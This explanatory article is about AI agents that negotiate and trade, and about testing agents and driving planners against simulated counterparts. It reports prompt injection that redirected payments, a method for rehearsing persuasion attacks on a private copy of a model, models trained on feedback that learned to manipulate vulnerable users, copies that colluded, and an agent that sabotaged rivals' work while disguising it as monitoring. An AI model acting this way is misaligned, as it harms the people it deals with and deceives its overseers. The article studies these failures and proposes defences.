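When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, seeing 100 search results instead of three cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

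Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the third only 13% of the time in its best test. These agents accepted the first offer, whereas an opening anchor influences a later price. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell.

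How much this costs customers depends on how much the offers differ. If prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12, the first offer averages $10 and the cheapest of three averages $9, so an agent that doesn't wait pays an average of $1 too much. If all the offers are the same, taking the first one costs nothing extra and saves time. How often agents chose the first offer therefore doesn't measure how much money customers lost.

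The researchers also gave some businesses misleading descriptions, which included false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about rivals, and prompt injection (text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business.

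These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist the same descriptions better. But the researchers wrote the descriptions in advance and didn't adapt them to each model. A business with money at stake could keep revising its description until it worked.

### Rehearsing against a copy

A customer can exploit an agent that always tries to please, just as a pedestrian can step in front of a car that always stops, because the response is predictable. The customer only needs to know that a message works, not why.

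A customer can often practise on a private copy of the agent's model, which a pedestrian can't do with a self-driving car. Suppose each new argument has a 1% chance of persuading the model to give a large discount. After 300 attempts, the customer has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of having found at least one that works. A shop owner might notice 300 strange messages from one customer, but wouldn't see messages sent to a private copy.

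The copy usually isn't exact, because the shop adds instructions and tools that the customer can't see. The same model may also answer differently the second time, so a rehearsed argument may fail. But it may also work on many other shops that use the same model, which justifies much more effort to find it. An argument that costs $200 to find and earns $20 per shop would lose money at one shop but bring in $20,000 from 1,000 shops. Robotaxis also share software faults, although a company can fix a shared fault everywhere at once.

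Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound into failures among many. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiments, copies of the same model could all make the same mistake or quickly start colluding. Agents also believed liars, and sometimes followed the majority when a minority held the key evidence. Having more copies check one another's work is therefore a weak defence against a persuasive lie.

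### Agents that exploit others

An agent that can predict how people react can also manipulate them, and a language model trained to earn approval may learn to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A test on 50 randomly chosen users could easily miss this, because it would include no vulnerable users 36% of the time.

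Agents also sometimes sabotage one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had to rewrite the same code in different programming languages, so their goals conflicted. According to 一水, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that kept shutting down its rivals' work, and disguised it as routine system monitoring so that the rivals wouldn't remove it.

Besides exploiting how others behave now, as in these cases, an agent can act to change what they learn, which is called opponent shaping. Suppose a seller starts at $100, raises its price by $5 after every sale and lowers it by $5 after every refusal. A buyer who values each item at $110 gets ten offers. If the buyer accepts every price below $110, it gains $35 in total. If it refuses the first six offers, it gives up some early gains but teaches the seller to charge less, and it can then buy at $70, $75, $80 and $85, for a total gain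 of $130.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) put this idea into mathematics in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learning agent improves its reward V₁ by adjusting its own settings θ₁ while treating the other agent's settings θ₂ as fixed. A shaping agent also considers Δθ₂, the change that the other agent is about to make as it learns:

ordinary: ∂V₁/∂θ₁

shaping: ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × dΔθ₂/dθ₁

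The extra term resembles the one that made Sadigh and colleagues' car edge over, except that the car predicted the driver's next move, while the shaping agent predicts what the other agent will learn next. Shaping doesn't have to be hostile. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents trained this way learned to reciprocate cooperation, while ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted the idea to language models. The trained agents steered other agents into exploitable behaviour in simple competitive games, including chicken, and improved cooperation in games with shared interests. The other agent was still learning in those games. Most deployed models don't learn from each conversation, so a customer can shape one only through its saved notes or through conversations the developer later trains it on. But people do keep learning, and each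 discount Claudius granted gave its customers a reason to ask for another.

### Putting limits in code

The simplest defence is a reservation value that the agent can't override. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any sale below cost or any purchase above budget, however persuasive the other party is. That would have blocked the zero prices in the newsroom and the purchases over budget in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. The check takes almost no computing power, but it also blocks the occasional sensible exception, such as selling food below cost when it is about to expire.

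The limit has to cover the whole transaction. If it applies only to the price, an agent can sell a $15 item at full price and then refund the $15. Seymour's record suggests this is a real danger, since refunds and credits rose as discounts fell. The code should check what the shop keeps after discounts, refunds, credits and free extras.

Even a complete limit only caps the loss. If an item costs the shop $10 and a customer would pay $18, the customer may still push the price down to $10 by persisting. To keep more of the $8 difference, the agent also needs a way to decide how fast to lower its price.

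### Letting a formula set the price

A formula can decide every offer and leave the language model to write the messages. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, propose this for brokers who hire lorries. With ten rounds to reach a deal, the broker's offer in round t is

offer = floor + (t/10)^(1/β) × (target − floor)

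where the floor is the lowest rate the broker might pay and the target is what its pricing software currently recommends. To set β, the formula divides 3 by the percentage gap between the floor and the target. With a floor of $2,000 and a target of $2,020, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so the broker has conceded 79% of the gap by round five. With a target of $2,150, the gap is 7.5% and β is 0.4, so it has conceded only 18%. It gives way quickly when there is little to gain by holding out.

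The target may change during a negotiation, and recalculating the formula could then produce an offer lower than the broker's last one. To prevent this, the system finds the point on the new curve that matches or slightly exceeds the last offer and continues from there. If the last offer is above the new target, the broker repeats it.

The study covers 115,125 simulated negotiations, but only 9,000 of them involved a language model. The most useful comparison is between the formula and GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small model that set its own prices. Both negotiated with the same five types of scripted carrier. Savings are scored from 0 (paying the broker's maximum) to 1 (paying the floor).

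| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average savings when there was a deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Deals with the most stubborn carriers | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Times the broker lowered its offer, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the formula performs about as well as the model. The formula's savings may be higher partly because it closed few deals with stubborn carriers, and those deals save less. If every failed negotiation counts as zero, both average savings of about 0.44 to 0.45. The model might also have lowered its offers less often if it had been instructed not to.

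Firmness can lose good deals. With stubborn carriers, the formula lost many deals that the broker could have afforded. These carriers walk away if the broker hasn't moved 60% of the way from its floor to its maximum by round eight. The target in the simulated loads was only halfway, and the formula never offers more than the target, so it could close these deals only if a price update raised the target.

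Making the formula firmer or softer hardly changed average savings across all negotiations in the larger set of rule-based tests. The firmest setting saved 0.775 per completed deal but closed only 57.5% of negotiations, while the softest saved 0.642 and closed 67.3%. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the averages were 0.45 and 0.43. An older formula with a fixed, fairly firm β did slightly better, at 0.48, although it sometimes lowered its offers. The study doesn't measure how much business a broker loses by lowering offers.

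A carrier who knows the broker's fixed formula can also exploit it by waiting, because the broker raises its offer as the deadline approaches, whatever the carrier says. In the rule-based tests, the broker saved 0.813 against carriers who conceded steadily but only 0.666 against those who held out until late. The target limits the broker's losses, and changing the formula's settings unpredictably might make waiting less attractive.

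Nguyen and colleagues argue that the design also resists prompt injection, because the part that sets prices never reads the carrier's messages. They didn't test this. In the runs with language-model carriers, the broker used message templates and had no language model to attack. A working system would still have to extract the carrier's price from its message, and a misleading message could make it read $2,400 as $2,040. The code should check the final contract as well as the offers.

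### Reputation and human approval

Code can enforce a price but can't verify that a restaurant has the parking it advertises. A record of past dealings can help, as long as the marketplace keeps it. Some businesses in Magentic Marketplace invented glowing reviews that misled weaker models. A bad record also has to be expensive to escape. The record hardly deters a seller that gains $50 by cheating and can open a new account for $5. Bansal and colleagues consider trust systems essential where agents can be manipulated, but agents in their market had no history with one another, so the experiments didn't test how well reputation works.

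People can also approve deals, and Bansal's team recommends keeping them involved when the stakes are high. In Project Vend, a person had to approve purchases. An employee also stopped Claudius and Seymour from signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price by telling them that American law bans such contracts. A price limit would not have caught the legal problem. But approving purchases doesn't stop an agent from giving away existing stock.

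Having users approve every deal would be too expensive for small trades. The median item in Project Deal cost $12, and a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents, about 4% of that price. It makes more sense to let small, ordinary deals through and ask users about unusual ones. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which would let them give some of their approval in advance.

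Human approval would probably not have helped the people whose agents ran on Haiku, because afterwards they rated their deals as fair as people with Opus agents rated theirs. A person can easily see that giving away a PlayStation is a bad deal, but not that a bike sold for $38 could have fetched $65. Detecting that kind of loss requires comparing what different agents get for the same item, as Anthropic did by running the market four times.

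## Can these abilities be tested without real counterparts?

Anthropic could compare agents in Project Deal because 69 of its employees took part. Tests with people are slow and expensive, and tests with cars can be dangerous, so developers often use recordings or simulated counterparts instead.

### Why recorded drivers can't react

An open-loop test compares the path a planner chooses with the path a human driver took in a recording. Unlike in the closed-loop tests described earlier, the planner doesn't control the car.

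Suppose that in a recording of the merge, the human driver stayed on the ramp and the driver behind held speed. In an open-loop test, a planner that edges over loses marks just for departing from the recording. If the test lets the planner drive but replays the other cars, the driver behind still holds speed, the gap stays at 8 m, and the cars may collide even though a real driver would have braked.

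A recording can also make a planner look better than it is. Suppose the human edged over in the recording and the driver behind slowed by 1 m/s. If the planner waits on the ramp instead, the gap will still grow to 12 m after four seconds, because the driver behind slows for a move the planner didn't make.

nuPlan, the simulator behind many of the earlier driving results, includes three kinds of test, which *NuPlan* (2021) sets out. One is open-loop. The other two are closed-loop, with traffic that either replays the recording or follows a simple rule. The scenes last 15 seconds and come from 1,300 hours of real driving. The closed-loop score is a weighted average multiplied by penalties for serious failures, so hitting another vehicle usually reduces a scene's score to zero.

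*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the three tests can rank planners in almost opposite orders.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, rule-following traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
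| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it receives no information about other road users. It projects the car's recent movement forward along the middle of the lane, which is usually close to what the human driver did. When it has to drive, its small errors build up and it can leave the road. Its poor closed-loop scores are therefore weak evidence of how it handles other drivers.

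PDM-Hybrid has twice the open-loop score of PDM-Closed but drives no better. It uses the same path as PDM-Closed for the first two seconds and adds a learned forecast after that, but the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds.

These results no longer hold for learned planners, since Gigaflow and TerraZero have both outscored PDM-Closed on the same everyday scenes, but the problem with open-loop scores remains.

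### Drivers who follow a rule

The rule-following drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* a safety margin. The numbers a and δ are fixed. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as s shrinks towards s*.

The IDM formula uses only what is ahead in the car's own path. A vehicle that edges half a metre towards the lane may get no response, but once it is in the way, the driver behind always brakes for it. This may be why researchers make opposite complaints about the model. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call such drivers "overly accommodating", but say that replayed drivers look too aggressive because they never change course. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*,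 describe an IDM car that forces its way through a junction as if the ego vehicle weren't there.

The rule may also favour planners that resemble it, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing the IDM drivers with ones trained on recorded traffic. The table shows the scores on a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
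|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed fell from first among these planners to third. Peng and colleagues consider the new test fairer, but it may instead favor planners trained to imitate people. It simulates only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle and replays the rest, so these planners benefit from staying close to the recorded path. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed still came first in both kinds of traffic.

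### Scoring the simulated drivers

Waymo's simulated-agents challenge measures how realistic learned driver models are. An entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The challenge uses nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road, to compare the simulations with what really happened.

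For each measure, the score for one road user is roughly

m = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

where p_t is the share of simulated values that fall in the same range as the recorded value at moment t. If a quarter of the simulated speeds match the recorded speed at one moment and half match at the next, the score over those two moments is √(0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35. The final score is a weighted average of all nine measures, with double weight for collisions and leaving the road.

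The scoring pools the simulated values from all 32 runs and all eight seconds, so the score for speed ignores timing. A simulated driver who slows before the ego vehicle edges over can score as well on speed as one who slows in response. Pooling also limited a perfect copy of the recording to a score of 0.722 in 2023, when the best entry scored 0.645.

Scores have risen since, although Waymo has changed the metric. Cornelisse and colleagues report realism scores of 0.68 for pure self-play drivers, 0.725 for self-play drivers that used a little human data, and 0.755 for a version of SMART that imitates recorded drivers. The imitator scored highest but collided more often than the self-play drivers that used human data.

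A simulated driver that behaves realistically may not react well to an unfamiliar car. In Waymo's challenge, each team supplies the software for the self-driving car as well as for the simulated drivers around it, and Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with self-driving software that their designers don't control. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) makes the self-driving car depart from what it did in the recording. Simulated drivers that had learned from data hit the car much less often than those that replayed recorded movements, but a version of the SMART model with better realism scores reacted slightly worse than the original.

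*AutoWorld* (2026) lets an independent planner drive the car. With a rule-based planner, the car's collision rate with simulated drivers was 34.5% for a system called Nexus and 10.5% for AutoWorld. Peng and colleagues, whose own drivers use the Nexus design, had measured 1.75% for Nexus in a different test. The two tests may count collisions differently, but the gap is so large that it is hard to know how far to trust either simulator.

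Developers may also want to test a car against unusually pushy drivers. According to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), most of the top models on Waymo's 2025 leaderboard can't be adjusted to simulate them. The paper's adjustable model scored 0.71.

Even a simulated driver that could be made pushy wouldn't learn to take advantage of the car, because the simulation restarts after a few seconds, whereas the players on the one-lane bridge had 20 rounds to learn that the car would reverse. If 5% of drivers cut in front of a new robotaxi at first and 20% do so a year later, a simulator trained on the early recordings will still have only 5% of drivers cut in.

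### Language models that play the user

Recorded conversations have the same problem as recorded traffic. If a user criticized a programming agent for saving a change to the shared code too early, that message no longer makes sense when a new agent waits for permission. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested a simulated user that could choose when to send each recorded message but had to keep to the script. In 96% of replays, the simulated user at some point just accepted the agent's work or told it to continue.

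Their own simulated user works from a list of what the real user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. To test it, the researchers told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. They scored each replay as

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

leaving out the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs eight messages where the real user sent five, it scores 0.8 × 6/9 ≈ 53%. The agent that avoided the mistakes did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. With the scripted user, its advantage could have been chance. The new simulator isn't faithful in every respect, though, since in about half of its replays it asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted.

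Many tests don't start from a real conversation. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with an agent running GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent's success rate with them reached as high as 77.8%.

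Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. The automatic check was also a poor measure of success, since people thought the agent had succeeded in about 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

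Simulated users can give nearly the right average success rate for an agent while overestimating it on some tasks and underestimating it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, spread evenly from those the agent never completed with simulated users to those it always did. Its average with simulated users was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with Americans. But with people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

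Selection probably explains part of the first gap. The researchers ran each task only five times with simulated users, and an agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task fails all five runs about a third of the time. Selection is a weaker explanation for the second gap, because good and bad luck are about equally likely in the middle of the range.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With real customers, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

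A harder simulated user isn't necessarily more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained a model called UserLM on real users' messages and found that assistants did worse with it. Zhou and colleagues also found that the agent in their tests succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, but they attribute this to UserLM's trouble following its instructions. For example, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

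### Ranking and training agents

Simulated users may still be good enough to show which agent is better. When *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave simulated users profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, the simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings.

More recent evidence is mixed. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that was best at ranking nine agents put 30 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order as real users' reactions did (Kendall's τ = 0.67, assuming no ties). A simulator that was more faithful to users' behaviour matched 26 pairs (τ = 0.44). In two replays of the same session, each with a different agent, the simulated user asked for a logo and a banner. It called both results "perfect", although one agent delivered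 the image files and the other only instructions for making them.

The same team added ten kinds of fault to simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Four existing sets of checks caught six at most. The team's own checks caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

Unrealistic simulated users matter more when developers train agents on them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant with a language model playing the user, then asked 283 people to compare assistants. The trained assistant beat the untrained version 51% of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time. Using a larger model for the first simulator didn't help, but using one for the second did.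 On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator made no clear difference to maths or programming, where the right answer usually doesn't depend on who asks.

Simulated opponents can mislead developers too. In a price negotiation in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people opened near the middle of the range that both sides could accept and settled there, at $230,000. Two small OpenAI models tended towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, whether they were buying or selling. A buyer's agent tested against such a seller would seem more skilled than it is. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a bargaining study in which groups of people and groups of models gained similar totals in different ways. The models made cautious offers that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An agent tested only against models might therefore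 get little practice at handling refusals.

### What a better test would contain

A better test would let simulated counterparts return and learn from earlier encounters. A simulated customer could keep notes on what worked, return to the same shop 20 times and pass the notes on to other customers. The important result would be how the shop's losses change between the first visit and the last, which an average over all 20 would hide. Simulated drivers could likewise learn across many encounters with one planner, provided they still drive like people.

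The test also needs several types of counterpart, with separate results for each. Suppose a shop agent earns $2 from an ordinary customer and loses $30 to one who knows how to exploit it. The shop makes $40 if five of its 100 customers are exploiters, but loses $120 if ten are. Nobody knows in advance how many exploiters there will be, and their number may grow if the exploit works.

Some counterparts should be real people with something to gain. The people in both τ-bench studies played customers by following written instructions, so they had little reason to talk the agent into a refund it shouldn't give. The journalists who got a PlayStation out of Claudius were a harder test. For cars, researchers can use driving simulators or very slow vehicles, although Soni and Fox's participants took more risks because they knew someone could stop the vehicle.

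People don't have to repeat every test. In their τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The smaller the difference researchers want to detect, the more conversations they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 64% and 78% success, they need about 160 conversations in each group. For a five-point gap, they need about 1,400 in each.
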